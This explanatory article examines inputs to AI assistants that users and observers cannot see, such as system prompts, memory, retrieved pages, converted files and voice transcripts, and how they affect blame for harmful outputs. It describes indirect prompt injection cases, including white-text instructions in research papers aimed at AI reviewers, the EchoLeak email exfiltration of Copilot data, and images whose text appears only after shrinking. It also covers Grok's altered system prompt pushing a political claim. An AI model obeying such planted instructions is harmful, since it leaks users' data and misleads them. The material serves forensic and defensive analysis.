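# Inputs users and observers cannot see and the attribution of blame for AI model outputs

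## What does a model receive that the visible transcript leaves out?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that take in a sequence of text and generate what comes next. The *context* is everything the model receives before it produces an output. It includes the user's messages and usually much more, such as standing instructions from the company behind the product, notes from earlier conversations, uploaded files and web pages the software has just fetched. Someone who reads the conversation on a screen, through a shared link or in a screenshot sees only the *visible transcript*, the messages shown there. Anything in the context that a given reader cannot see is a *hidden input* for that reader.

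The difference between what a model receives and what the transcript shows matters when an output does harm and people argue about whose fault it was. In November 2024, for example, a student asked Google's Gemini for homework help and it told the student to die. Readers of the shared conversation disagreed over whether an input missing from the page had caused the reply. *Causal attribution* means finding which inputs made a difference to an output. Blame also depends on other things, such as who supplied those inputs and what they could have foreseen. People who do not know what the model received are guessing at both the cause and who is to blame.

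### How software assembles a context

A language model keeps nothing between one request and the next. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (Mason, 2026) explains that with coding agents, which open files and run commands as well as chat, software on the user's side rebuilds the whole context and sends it with every request. That context includes the message history, descriptions of the available tools and the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before the user's messages. A conversation that looks continuous is therefore a series of separate requests, each with its own context.

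OpenAI has published how its coding agent, Codex, assembles the model's input, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026). Before the user's first message, the software inserts a description of which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission. It can then add instructions from a settings file and from several other places on the user's machine. It next adds a note giving the current folder, followed by the user's message. OpenAI's server puts a system message, the tool descriptions and a set of general instructions in front of all this, and the server alone controls the content of the system message. If the model responds by requesting a tool, say to open a file, the software runs the tool, appends the result and calls the model again. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls between a user's message and the reply.

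Ordinary chat products insert material too. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (preferences the user has written in the settings), stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT selects what seems relevant to each response, so the material can change from one reply to the next.

The model may also not receive everything in the transcript, because every model has a maximum input length and long conversations can exceed it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behavior, warns that ChatGPT truncates such conversations and that the user may not know which parts the model still receives. Codex replaces the older material with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted, so even a user who inspects the files cannot read that item. Some agents also hand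 work to helper models with their own contexts. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes helpers that use tens of thousands of tokens (units of text, roughly a word or part of a word) and return a summary of one or two thousand. A copy of the main context would contain the summary but not the material behind it.

### One sequence, with role markers

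Software joins all these parts into a single sequence of tokens, each represented by a number, and passes it to the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the documentation for two models that anyone can download, contains a short, complete example. A special token opens a system message, which gives the model's name, the current date and the amount of reasoning to do. Another pair of markers encloses a message from the developer, who asks for a friendly tone and describes a function for looking up the weather. The user's seven-word question about the weather in San Francisco comes third. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there with a line of reasoning and a call to the weather function. The format sorts the model's output into channels, reserving one called "final" for answers to users and putting the reasoning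 in another.

Role markers indicate where a message came from and how much weight it should carry. For these models, OpenAI ranks system messages first, then developer, user, assistant and tool messages. Even in the complete sequence, a "user" marker on a passage does not prove that the person typed it. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI uses the user role for whatever end users submit, but also as a "catch-all" for other data that the model is supposed to have. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which proposes a notation for writing down what agents receive, likewise allows observations and tool results under the user role. Codex puts its note about the current folder under that role. Developers can also submit "assistant" messages that no model generated.

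The markers also affect what the model does, so a transcript can preserve every word and still omit something that mattered. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave models a wrong claim inside their own earlier reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and asked for an audit. They then repeated the test with an identical copy of the claim placed in a user message, a tool result or a block labelled as memory. In 10 of 12 pairings of model and task, at least one of these placements made the models significantly more likely to name and reject the error, with gains of 23 to 93 percentage points. The role does not explain all of the gain. The baseline had no second copy of the claim, and a test on one model, using plain brackets and tags without a role, found that setting the claim apart from the surrounding text accounted for some of the gain. Each pairing had only 30 problems,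 but effects this large are still a good reason to record the markers along with the words.

### One question and its context

The following example uses invented figures. A pharmacy chain runs a chat assistant on a model rented from an AI company. The chain's own software handles memory and web search. A customer who has used the assistant before uploads the leaflet that came with a prescription, exchanges a few messages and then types a twelve-word question: "Can I take ibuprofen with the tablets my doctor prescribed last week?" The customer later sends a relative a link to the conversation.

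| Part of the context | Author | Tokens | User sees it? | Reader of the link? | Pharmacy chain? | AI company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's system message | AI company | 300 | No | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Pharmacy's system prompt | Pharmacy chain | 1,200 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tool descriptions | Pharmacy chain | 500 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Custom instructions | User, months ago | 60 | In settings | No | Yes | Yes |
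| Memory of earlier chats | Software, from the user's words | 350 | Perhaps a summary, in settings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier messages in this chat | User and model | 700 | Yes | If the link includes them | Yes | Yes |
| Text extracted from the leaflet | Drug manufacturer | 2,400 | The original file only | File name at most | Yes | Yes |
| The question | User | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning before the answer | Model | 450 | Summary at most | No | Summary at most | Yes |
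| Web page found by search | Website's owner | 3,000 | A link | Perhaps a link | Yes | Yes |

The question makes up 15 of roughly 9,000 tokens. The user can read about 8% of the total in the chat window, and the relative can perhaps read less. A "yes" in the last two columns means access while the request runs, but doesn't guarantee that anyone kept a copy. For example, Bolin mentions that some OpenAI customers have opted out of data retention.

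Proportions like these are plausible. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* presents a sample session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and marks what the user's terminal displays. About 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything, and the user's first request is 45 tokens long. Over the session, the main context takes in about 22,200 tokens. The terminal displays about 3,700 of them in full, reduces another 10,500 to one-line notices, and never shows the remaining 8,100 or so. Anthropic calls the counts representative, so they are closer to a worked example than a measurement. Mason measured 857 real sessions and found that descriptions of unused tools made up 11.0% of the input tokens and stale tool results another 8.7%, none of it typed by the user. Coding agents read far more files than a chat assistant does, though, so the user's words would take up a larger share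 of a plain chat with no tools or memory.

### Who may share the blame

Suppose the assistant replies "Yes, at the usual dose," and the combination makes the customer ill. The table lists four kinds of author, besides the model, who might have contributed.

The *user* may have uploaded the wrong leaflet, or asked months ago for short answers without warnings. The *deployer* is the company or person who builds a product on the model or puts it to use, here the pharmacy chain. Its system prompt might discourage the assistant from sending customers to a doctor, or its software might have garbled a table in the leaflet. The *provider* is the AI company that runs the model. It wrote the first message in the context, and it is also the party to examine if nothing in the context was wrong and the model still gave a wrong answer. *Third-party authors*, such as the website's owner, may never learn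 that the conversation took place. Their text may be mistaken, or it may contain a *prompt injection*, a passage planted so that the model treats it as an instruction.

One party can fill two of these positions. OpenAI is both the provider and the deployer of ChatGPT, and a programmer who writes their own instruction files for Codex is a user doing some of a deployer's work.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when two instructions conflict, a model should give priority to the one with higher authority. Web pages and other tool results have no authority by default under the Model Spec, so a model that obeys a planted instruction has departed from its provider's design. Others may share the fault with the provider. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an injection that makes an agent send private information to a stranger. It lists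 the malicious page as one cause and the system's failure to filter its inputs as another, and notes that each suggests a different remedy, often by a different party. In the pharmacy case, a planted sentence on the web page could likewise be the cause of the answer, while the chain bears some blame for letting its assistant search the open web for medical advice.

The columns also show why it makes little sense to call an input hidden without saying from whom. The customer wrote the custom instructions, but the relative has no sign that they exist. The pharmacy chain can read its own system prompt but perhaps not the AI company's message above it. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that developers may be unaware of its system messages and may not receive the model's reasoning. Even the provider, with a "yes" in every row, lacks a record of what the end user saw in another company's application.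 The Model Spec also says that in such applications the model cannot know how its inputs and outputs relate to what the end user sees, and a copy of the context would not contain that information either. To learn what was on the customer's screen, an investigator would have to ask the pharmacy chain or the customer.

### Missing, altered and cropped

A visible transcript can fall short of the context in three ways, and they call for different evidence.

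Some inputs are never displayed, such as the pharmacy's system prompt. Claude Code can also run small programs after each edit, and their output enters the context without appearing in the terminal. Some products disclose part of what the model received. ChatGPT may list the memories and files that contributed to a response, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor, and shared links omit memory sources. An empty list is therefore weak evidence that nothing else was in the context.

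Other inputs appear in the transcript, but in a different form from what the model received. A Claude Code user sees "Read auth.ts" where the model gets 2,400 tokens of code. The customer in the example sees a neatly laid-out leaflet, while the model gets extracted text, possibly with the columns of a dosage table out of order. This difference is easier to miss than an input that isn't shown at all, because the reader sees something and has no reason to doubt it. In long conversations, the transcript can also show more than the model has. Early messages remain on the screen after the software has replaced them with a summary or dropped them, so a reader may fault the model for ignoring a warning that was no longer in its context.

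The last kind of gap comes from the person who shares the conversation. If the customer sends the relative a screenshot of only the question and the reply, the relative doesn't see the 700 tokens of earlier messages, even though the product displayed them faithfully. Those messages might include the customer's statement that the prescription was for vitamin D, which would make the "yes" look like a fair response to a mistaken description. The customer could clear this up by sending the rest of the chat, without any records from the pharmacy or the AI company.

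## How can voice, files and web pages tell the model something the user did not see?

A spoken question, an uploaded photograph and a link to a web page all appear in the visible transcript, but not in the form the model processes. Software first converts each one, for example by extracting a document's text or shrinking an image, and the user rarely sees the result.

### Two ways of handling speech

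In some voice products, a speech recogniser turns the recording into text, a language model answers the text, and a third model reads the answer aloud. OpenAI built the original ChatGPT Voice this way, and acknowledges that information could get lost between the models. For example, if a user says "oh great, just delete everything" in a sarcastic tone, the language model receives only the words, as does anyone who later reads the transcript.

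Dictation uses only the first part of this chain. According to OpenAI's *Voice Dictation* help page, ChatGPT returns the recogniser's text to the user, who can edit it before sending. Anthropic uses dictated text to prompt Claude as if the user had typed it. The transcript then accurately records what the model received, though it may not match what the user said. If the user says "fifteen milligrams" and the recogniser writes "fifty", the model answers a question about fifty. The recogniser made the mistake, and the user may have sent the text without checking it.

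Other products use a single model that takes in audio directly. This model can respond to tone, hesitation and background noise, which a written transcript doesn't preserve. The text on the screen may also come from a separate source. ChatGPT has displayed a live transcript during voice chats since November 2025, as Engadget's *Now you can use ChatGPT Voice without leaving your chat* describes. In the voice service that OpenAI sells to developers, this kind of text is not what the model received, though it is natural to assume so.

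### Where the live transcript comes from

According to OpenAI's *Realtime* documentation, the developer's application streams microphone audio to a buffer on OpenAI's server. In the usual setup, a speech detector marks where someone started and stopped talking, and the server adds that stretch of audio to the conversation as a user message. The model answers from the audio. A separate speech recognition model can also produce a transcript, which may arrive before or after the answer. OpenAI warns that the transcript may differ from the model's interpretation and calls it "a rough guide".

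The developer controls much of this. In OpenAI's settings, transcription is off unless the developer turns it on, and an optional noise filter alters the sound before it reaches the speech detector or the model. The developer can also give the recogniser a language, a prompt and a list of keywords, so the displayed text can also depend on inputs the user does not see. The pharmacy chain from the earlier example might supply a list of drug names, which would help the recogniser with "ibuprofen" but could also make it mistake other words for drug names.

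In *Gemini Live API*, a post on Google's forum about a similar service, a developer reports saying "My wifi doesn't work". The transcript read "My wife isn't well", but the model responded to the wifi problem. Anyone reading that conversation would see the assistant answer news of a sick wife with help for a broken connection. They might call the model callous or defective when only the transcript was wrong.

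The recogniser may also get a sentence right while the voice model misinterprets the same audio, so the reader sees a clear request that the model seems to have ignored. The reader can't tell from the transcript whether the recogniser made an error, the model misinterpreted the audio, or the model interpreted everything correctly and answered badly.

In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Realtime Transcription Mismatch and gpt 4o transcribe latest*, developers also report phrases that are in the audio but not in the transcript, phrases in the transcript but not in the audio, and text in a different language from the speech. One developer reports that the assistant's speech often differs from the text supplied for it. These complaints don't show how common the problem is, but OpenAI's documentation describes one way the software can miss speech. After a long enough pause, the server can add a supposedly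 silent stretch of audio to the conversation and prompt the model to respond. If the detector missed speech in that audio, the model may respond to it, and on the screen it would appear to answer a question that nobody had asked.

### Other people in the room

The server files the audio under the user role no matter who is speaking, so a "user message" can include speech from a television or a relative. Voice models are supposed to ignore speech that isn't meant for them. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that listen and speak at the same time do this. The researchers played each model conversations containing background speech or remarks addressed to someone else, then checked whether it stayed silent at that point and whether its later reply left out the irrelevant speech.

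OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 stayed silent in 93.5% of the tests, but in about 26% of those cases its later reply failed the second check, which another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, scored. The failure rates for the commercial voice models from Google, xAI and Alibaba were between 19% and 25%. Silence is therefore weak evidence that a remark had no effect. Suppose the pharmacy's customer asks about ibuprofen by voice and a partner calls from the kitchen, "You're only on vitamins, aren't you?" The model may not respond to the remark but still base its answer on it. The transcript might omit the remark, or merge it with the customer's question so that the customer appears to have given the false information.

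A model may also receive the user's speech correctly but follow conflicting text in its context. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) paired recordings with transcripts that had one wrong detail, such as "five cats" when the speaker said "three cats". Billa warned the models that the transcript might be incorrect and told them to answer from the audio. Gemini 2.0 Flash still followed the wrong transcript in 16.6% of trials and GPT-4o in 23.2%. When Billa replaced the recording with an accurate written version, the rates fell to 1.6% and 0.9%. The models could extract the right answer from the audio but gave it too little weight when text contradicted it. They followed the wrong transcript much more often in Chinese (31.8% and 42.8%) than in English (8.1% and 11.3%).

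Both of those models are old, and newer ones may do better. The problem still matters in practice because voice assistants often receive written records along with the speech. A customer might say "I stopped the blood thinner in March" while the pharmacy's database still lists the drug. If the assistant goes by the database, its answer is based on a record the customer never saw, even though the customer spoke clearly and the displayed transcript is accurate.

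### How often recognisers get it wrong

Word error rate, the usual measure, counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. The best systems now score about 2%. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, which tests recognisers on parliamentary speeches, company earnings calls and conversations with voice agents, lists 1.9% for ElevenLabs' Scribe v3 and 3.3% for OpenAI's GPT Transcribe. Whisper Large v3, an older OpenAI model that anyone can download, scores between 4.1% and 10.1% depending on which company hosts it. At a 3.3% error rate, a customer who speaks 200 words can expect six or seven errors in the transcript.

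Live transcription is harder, because the recogniser must produce text before it has the whole recording. Artificial Analysis (2026) found error rates from 3.6% to 11.9% among live systems in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT Realtime Whisper, which developers can choose for the displayed transcript, had an error rate of 7.5% in the first text it returned after the speaker stopped and 5.1% in its final version. A user who reads the screen early may therefore see different text from what the application saves. Error rates also vary by language. The model that scores 2.0% on the leaderboard averages 5.2% over 60 languages on another test, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026).

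Word error rates treat all mistakes alike, so dropping "not" counts the same as dropping "um". They also give little information about how often the recogniser writes something nobody said, which is the error that matters most in a dispute. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder, through Whisper. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence. Inventions were more common in the transcripts of speakers who paused for longer.

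Several 2026 studies show that the problem persists and depends heavily on the audio. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tests Whisper on recordings without speech and searches large collections of real recordings for failures. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tests newer recognisers on noise. For *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), people listened to clips from earnings calls and marked invented words in the output of seven recognisers.

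| Audio | Recogniser | Clips with invented text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room, no speech (42 clips) | Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | Zolkepli |
| Noise only | Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR, FunASR | 25.2–29.3% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
| Meetings recorded from a distance | One model in production use | 2.9% | Zolkepli |
| Earnings calls | One model in production use | 0.4% | Zolkepli |
| Earnings-call clips chosen for difficulty | Seven recognisers | 21.4–43.8% | Barański and colleagues |

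None of these figures is a general rate for everyday use. Barański and colleagues picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed. Zolkepli's automatic search of meetings and calls counted runaway repetitions and words written where a detector found no speech, so it would have missed most words invented in the middle of a sentence. The comparison still suggests that the transcript of a clear sentence spoken close to the microphone is fairly reliable, while text that appears during a pause or over background noise deserves little trust.

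Barański and colleagues found that all seven recognisers tended to invent the same few phrases, including "okay" and "thank you", and six of the seven also invented "yes". These additions are harmless in the minutes of an earnings call, but they would matter a great deal if an agent had just asked for permission to make a payment and the transcript was the only evidence of consent. The team used a language model to score the inventions, and it rated a quarter to more than a third of them, depending on the recogniser, as severely changing the meaning.

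Reducing the number of words a speech recogniser invents can make it miss more real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper whose training had included audio without speech. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of the short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the standard model. Zolkepli's own retrained version wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases, though it still wrote words for nearly half of the real recordings without voices. An investigator who knows which recogniser produced a transcript can at least ask which of the two errors it tends to make.

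### Having the same model transcribe

OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) offers developers a partial remedy. After each spoken turn, the application sends the voice model a second request, instructing it to transcribe the user's last turn word for word and do nothing else. The server keeps the transcript out of the conversation, so it can't influence later answers. The request can include the whole conversation so far or only the latest turn.

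When the model has the whole conversation, it can use earlier turns to resolve unclear words. In OpenAI's demonstration, a caller to an imaginary insurance company spelled out his name, Minhajul Hoque, and repeated it later. The separate recogniser wrote the repeated name as "Minhaj ul Haq", and in another turn it left out the words "this is important". The voice model's transcript got both right. In OpenAI's examples, transcribing with the voice model cost 3 to 5 times as much as using the separate recogniser when the request included only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much when it included the full conversation.

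Using the same model for the transcript removes one source of disagreement, but the transcript still comes from a second run with different instructions, so it doesn't show how the model interpreted the audio when it answered. In OpenAI's own sample output, a caller gave a policy number that the voice model transcribed as X007-PX75 and the separate recogniser transcribed as AG007-PX75. The assistant, running on the same voice model, read the number back as EG007-PX75. The caller corrected it, and both transcripts recorded the correction accurately, but the assistant repeated EG007-PX75. The better transcript is good evidence of what the caller said, but it doesn't show whether the model misinterpreted the audio or interpreted it correctly and then spoke the wrong letters.

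The model can also add words. In one sample turn, the separate recogniser wrote "Hello", while the voice model's transcript read "Hello. How can I help you today?", which sounds much more like the assistant than the caller. OpenAI's usage log shows no audio for that request, so the model may have composed the greeting from its written instructions. This isn't certain, because the log also shows no audio for turns in another session that the model transcribed correctly. In Billa's test on English and Japanese, making Gemini 2.0 Flash write out the speech before answering raised the rate at which it followed conflicting text from 19% to 33%. A long written conversation in the context might similarly influence a model's transcription.

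The recording is better evidence than either transcript. Developers can retrieve the server's copy of the user's audio after noise filtering and speech detection. If the application also kept the original microphone audio, an investigator can compare the two to see whether the filter removed a word. Products keep recordings for different lengths of time. OpenAI keeps dictation audio as long as the chat is in the user's history, while Anthropic deletes Claude's once it has the text. Even a recording may not settle what was said. Barański and colleagues' annotators often found mistakes in the existing human transcripts of the earnings calls, and their arbitrator marked 14% of the difficult clips as inaudible.

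When the output of a voice system is disputed, the words that caused it may have come from the user, someone else in the room or a speech recogniser that transcribed words nobody spoke. The user is best placed to notice a bad transcript, but usually has no reason to watch the screen while talking. The deployer chose the recogniser and its settings, and could compare recordings with transcripts before relying on them, particularly where a spoken "yes" triggers a payment.

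### Documents: the page and the extracted text

A PDF file consists mainly of instructions for placing characters at particular positions on a page. People see columns, headings and tables, but a program that extracts the text has to work out the reading order from the positions or take the characters in the order the file stores them. It usually discards their size and colour.

Suppose the pharmacy leaflet lists medicines the patient may take in the left column and medicines to avoid in the right. A program that reads straight across the page will mix the two lists, and may put ibuprofen, from the right column, directly after paracetamol, from the left. If the model receives only this mixed text and approves ibuprofen, someone reading the leaflet will think it ignored a clear warning.

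Many scanned documents have an invisible layer of text behind the picture of the page, which scanning software adds so that people can search the file. If the software misreads "0.5 mg" as "5 mg", the page still shows the correct dose, but a program that extracts the hidden text passes the wrong one to the model.

Software can avoid these problems by giving the model an image of each page, with or without the extracted text, but small print may become illegible. OpenAI's settings let developers choose low or high detail for a file, or leave the choice to the system, which uses high-quality rendering for GPT-5.6 and later models. The same leaflet can therefore reach two models in quite different forms, even though the chat shows the same file name.

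The model may also receive a reduced copy of a user's photograph. OpenAI's detail setting for images has four values: low, high, auto and original. As the name of the last one implies, the others may not deliver the picture as the user took it. If a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels is shrunk to 1,000 by 750, the copy has one sixteenth of the pixels, and a letter that was 20 pixels high is now 5. A user can zoom in on a label on the phone and read the dose, but the model has only the smaller copy and may guess.

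Shrinking an image can also make writing appear, because it blends neighbouring pixels. An attacker who knows the shrinking method can prepare a picture whose writing is legible only in the smaller version. An investigator who compares the model's answer with the original picture would not see those words, and so needs the copy that the model received.

In faults like these, the words that led to the output came from whoever wrote the document, but conversion software garbled them. Usually the deployer chose that software, or the provider did in a product such as ChatGPT. Either could have noticed the problem by comparing a sample of pages with the extracted text. The user could have noticed it only if the product showed what the model received.

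### Hidden instructions in research papers

In 2025 researchers from 14 universities hid instructions in their papers asking AI systems for a favourable review, according to an investigation by the newspaper Nikkei summarised in *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025). The instructions were in white or tiny lettering, so a person reading the page would see blank space. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot would pass the instructions on without knowing it, and might receive warm praise for the paper.

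The people involved in such a case see different things. The reviewer's transcript contains a file name, a request for a review and a favourable answer. The conference's organisers may receive only the review, with no sign that a chatbot was involved. The author knows about the instruction but usually can't tell whether anyone used a model. The best place to look for the instruction is the paper itself, since selecting all the text on a page or copying it into a plain document will often reveal white text.

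Finding a hidden instruction does not prove that it changed the review. The paper may be good, or the model may have disregarded the instruction. To find out, someone would have to give the same model the same paper without the instruction, preferably many times, and compare the reviews. But the author still tried to manipulate the review by planting the text, and a conference can object to that without showing that it worked. The reviewer may also be at fault for leaving the model to make a judgment that the conference had asked a person to make.

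Conferences themselves have started to use models, which changes who is responsible for checking. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence used one to generate a review of every submission to its 2026 conference, according to Wang and colleagues. An organiser that does this is a deployer. It has all the files before the model does, so it can search them for text that extraction software finds but a reader can't see. If a review looks suspicious, it can also use a tracing tool such as the one from Wang and colleagues.

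When a planted instruction skews a review, the instruction's author wrote the decisive words. A reviewer who used a chatbot could have found the instruction with a simple check but had little reason to suspect one. An organiser that runs its own AI reviews has less excuse for missing it, particularly since the 2025 cases became public.

### Web pages, email and other retrieved content

The paper's author knew that a reviewer would open the file, but someone who plants text in retrieved content may have no contact with the user at all. *Indirect prompt injection* means placing instructions in material that the model's software will later fetch, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The user asks an ordinary question, the software retrieves the material and adds it to the context, and the model follows the planted instructions alongside or instead of the user's. Role markers and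 training make this less likely, but neither physically separates instructions from data.

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can answer questions from a company's emails and documents. In 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs showed that they could send an email containing instructions, which entered the assistant's context, and extract sensitive information without the user knowing or clicking on anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues cite it as an example of how unreliable agents still are.

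The visible transcript would have been little help to a victim of such an attack. Someone who asks an office assistant about a project sees only the question and the answer. The email is in the inbox, perhaps unopened, and nothing on the screen connects it to the conversation. A colleague who reviewed the chat later might wrongly conclude that the user had asked for something improper or that the model had leaked the data on its own. The evidence against both conclusions would be in the retrieved email, which neither person would know to look for.

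Much of the danger depends on what the agent can access. Ezell and colleagues point out that an agent with more tools or privileges than its task requires gives an attacker more to exploit. If an assistant that summarises public web pages can also read private mail and contact outside addresses, an attack can expose secrets as well as produce a misleading summary. Wang and colleagues mention a similar weakness in Slack AI, a search assistant for the workplace chat service Slack, which drew on both public and private material. An attacker could influence the answers other people received by posting text in a public channel. Ezell and colleagues also note that even a tool's description can carry planted instructions.

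Wang and colleagues distinguish prompt injection, which plants instructions, from *knowledge corruption*, in which the attacker plants false statements for the model to repeat. A model that repeats a false statement is using the page as a source of information, as its provider intended, whereas obeying a planted command departs from the provider's design. In the pharmacy case, a page that wrongly calls a combination of drugs safe could produce the same harmful "yes" as a hidden command. The provider would be less to blame for the false claim, and attention would shift to the pharmacy chain and to whoever wrote the page, whether someone with bad intentions or a site owner who made an honest mistake.

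Success rates for injection attacks help a company decide which protections to buy, but they are little help in explaining a single incident. The rates depend on the model, the filters around it and how many attempts the attacker makes. If a planted email works once in 200 attempts, to take an invented figure, an attacker who sends it to 1,000 employees can still expect about five successes. A low rate also doesn't show that a particular strange answer had an innocent cause. An investigator starts from an answer that has already gone wrong, and injections may be far more common among such answers than among all conversations. It is more useful to check whether the context contained planted text and, if so, whether the answer changes without it.

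The user might try to check by opening the cited link, but this often fails because the page may have changed since the model's software fetched it, or its text may include passages that a browser doesn't display. If the product stores memories, a planted passage can also leave a note that affects later conversations, long after the page has left the context.

When a model retrieves content, the words that decide its output usually come from someone the user does not know. That person is not always the site's owner, who may not know what a visitor wrote in a comment. The user could rarely have noticed these words. The deployer and the provider handled the full text when their software fetched it, and either could have filtered it, limited what the model could do after reading it, or kept a copy.

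## How do system prompts and memory change an answer?

System prompts and memories are usually even less visible on screen than files and web pages, but they can affect every answer a product gives. A company sends the same system prompt with all its users' conversations. Memories differ between accounts and often come from things the user said months ago.

### What a system prompt changes

Deployers use system prompts to set an assistant's name, tone, subject and limits. The pharmacy chain might instruct its assistant to discuss only medicines, keep answers short and recommend a pharmacist in doubtful cases. These instructions outrank the user's, so one sentence in a system prompt can change the answers in thousands of conversations.

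Researchers measure the effect by asking the same question under different system prompts. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models with 72 system prompts. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing risky requests or asking for clarification, each written at three levels of detail with three wordings per level. The requests came from existing safety tests, and some were harmless but sounded dangerous. Under prompts that emphasised refusal, the models refused 20.8% of requests, compared with 15.5% under the other prompts. Prompts that emphasised clarification raised the share of replies asking for it from 32.3% to 47.4%. Two chatbots that treat the same question differently may therefore be running on the same model.

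The researchers also wanted to know whether a prompt made a model better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, or just readier to refuse both. They used signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

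d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. A lower c means it refuses more readily. For example, a model that refuses 80% of dangerous requests and 10% of harmless ones has a d′ of 2.1. If a new prompt raises those rates to 90% and 20%, d′ is still 2.1, but c falls from 0.2 to −0.2. The model now refuses more dangerous requests only because it refuses more requests of both kinds.

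Gupta and Tanwisuth found mostly this second kind of change. The average c was 0.55 under prompts to answer and 0.30 under prompts to refuse, and it moved in the same direction in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, that shift would raise refusals of dangerous requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. The prompts had much less effect on d′, which depended mainly on the model. If a chatbot helps with a dangerous request, its system prompt may have made it more lenient. But if it generally fails to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, the problem more likely comes from the model, and so from the provider.

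There is less evidence for the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 of the requests in the refusal analysis. A small language model sorted the replies into categories, and a human checker agreed with the final labels on 69% of a sample. Each test prompt also had a single priority, whereas a real one may contain dozens of rules.

Where information appears in the context may also matter. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models from 2024, in either the system prompt or a user message, that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as Christians or socialists. They then asked for a description of each group, and a separate program scored how negative the descriptions were. For each group described, the researchers calculated the difference between the most and least negative scores across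 all the supposed audiences, then averaged these differences. Five of the six models varied their descriptions more when the system prompt identified the user. The gap between the two positions was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335, and practically zero for GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude described centrists as people who "serve to maintain the status quo", but when the user message did so, it described them neutrally, as people who draw on ideas from both left and right.

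However, this comparison changed more than the position, because the system prompt also instructed the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity" and the user message did not. That instruction may account for some of the difference, perhaps much of it. The result is still relevant to products whose deployers write lines like this to personalise answers. In a second experiment, the models ranked candidates for scarce resources such as organ transplants. In five of the six models, identifying the user in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those given without that information, even though the user's identity had no bearing on who should come first.

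The same model can also give different answers on a company's website and through its developer service. Anthropic adds published instructions on political even-handedness to conversations on the Claude website, but not to requests that developers send directly. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 1,000 pairs of political requests with and without those instructions. The instructions made the model's tone toward the two sides more alike, raising one score from 39.3% to 50.8%, but lowered a helpfulness score from 64.3% to 52.4%. An investigator who tries to reproduce a website screenshot through the developer service could get a noticeably different answer and wrongly conclude that someone had faked the screenshot.

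### Grok in May 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people who tag it on the social network X. It failed badly twice in 2025, and xAI offered an explanation each time, so the two cases show how far outsiders can check a company's account of a hidden input.

Early on May 14, Grok began mentioning claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that one person had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service and another had asked about a baseball player's salary. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

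The public evidence supported part of this. People asked about unrelated things and got replies about the same subject, so the cause had to be something the conversations shared other than the questions. The broadcaster CNBC also reproduced the behavior, which made forged screenshots an unlikely explanation. A changed system prompt would fit these facts well, but so would a faulty update to the model or a search tool that kept returning the same pages.

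Outsiders could not check that the change was unauthorized, which mattered most for blame. They could not see who had edited the prompt or whether a manager had approved it. Even if xAI's account was accurate, the company was responsible for a review process that one person could get around. It had blamed an employee for a similar change three months earlier. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that users found instructions for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer attributed that line to a colleague who had joined from OpenAI. Two such incidents in three months make it harder to treat either one as a single person's lapse.

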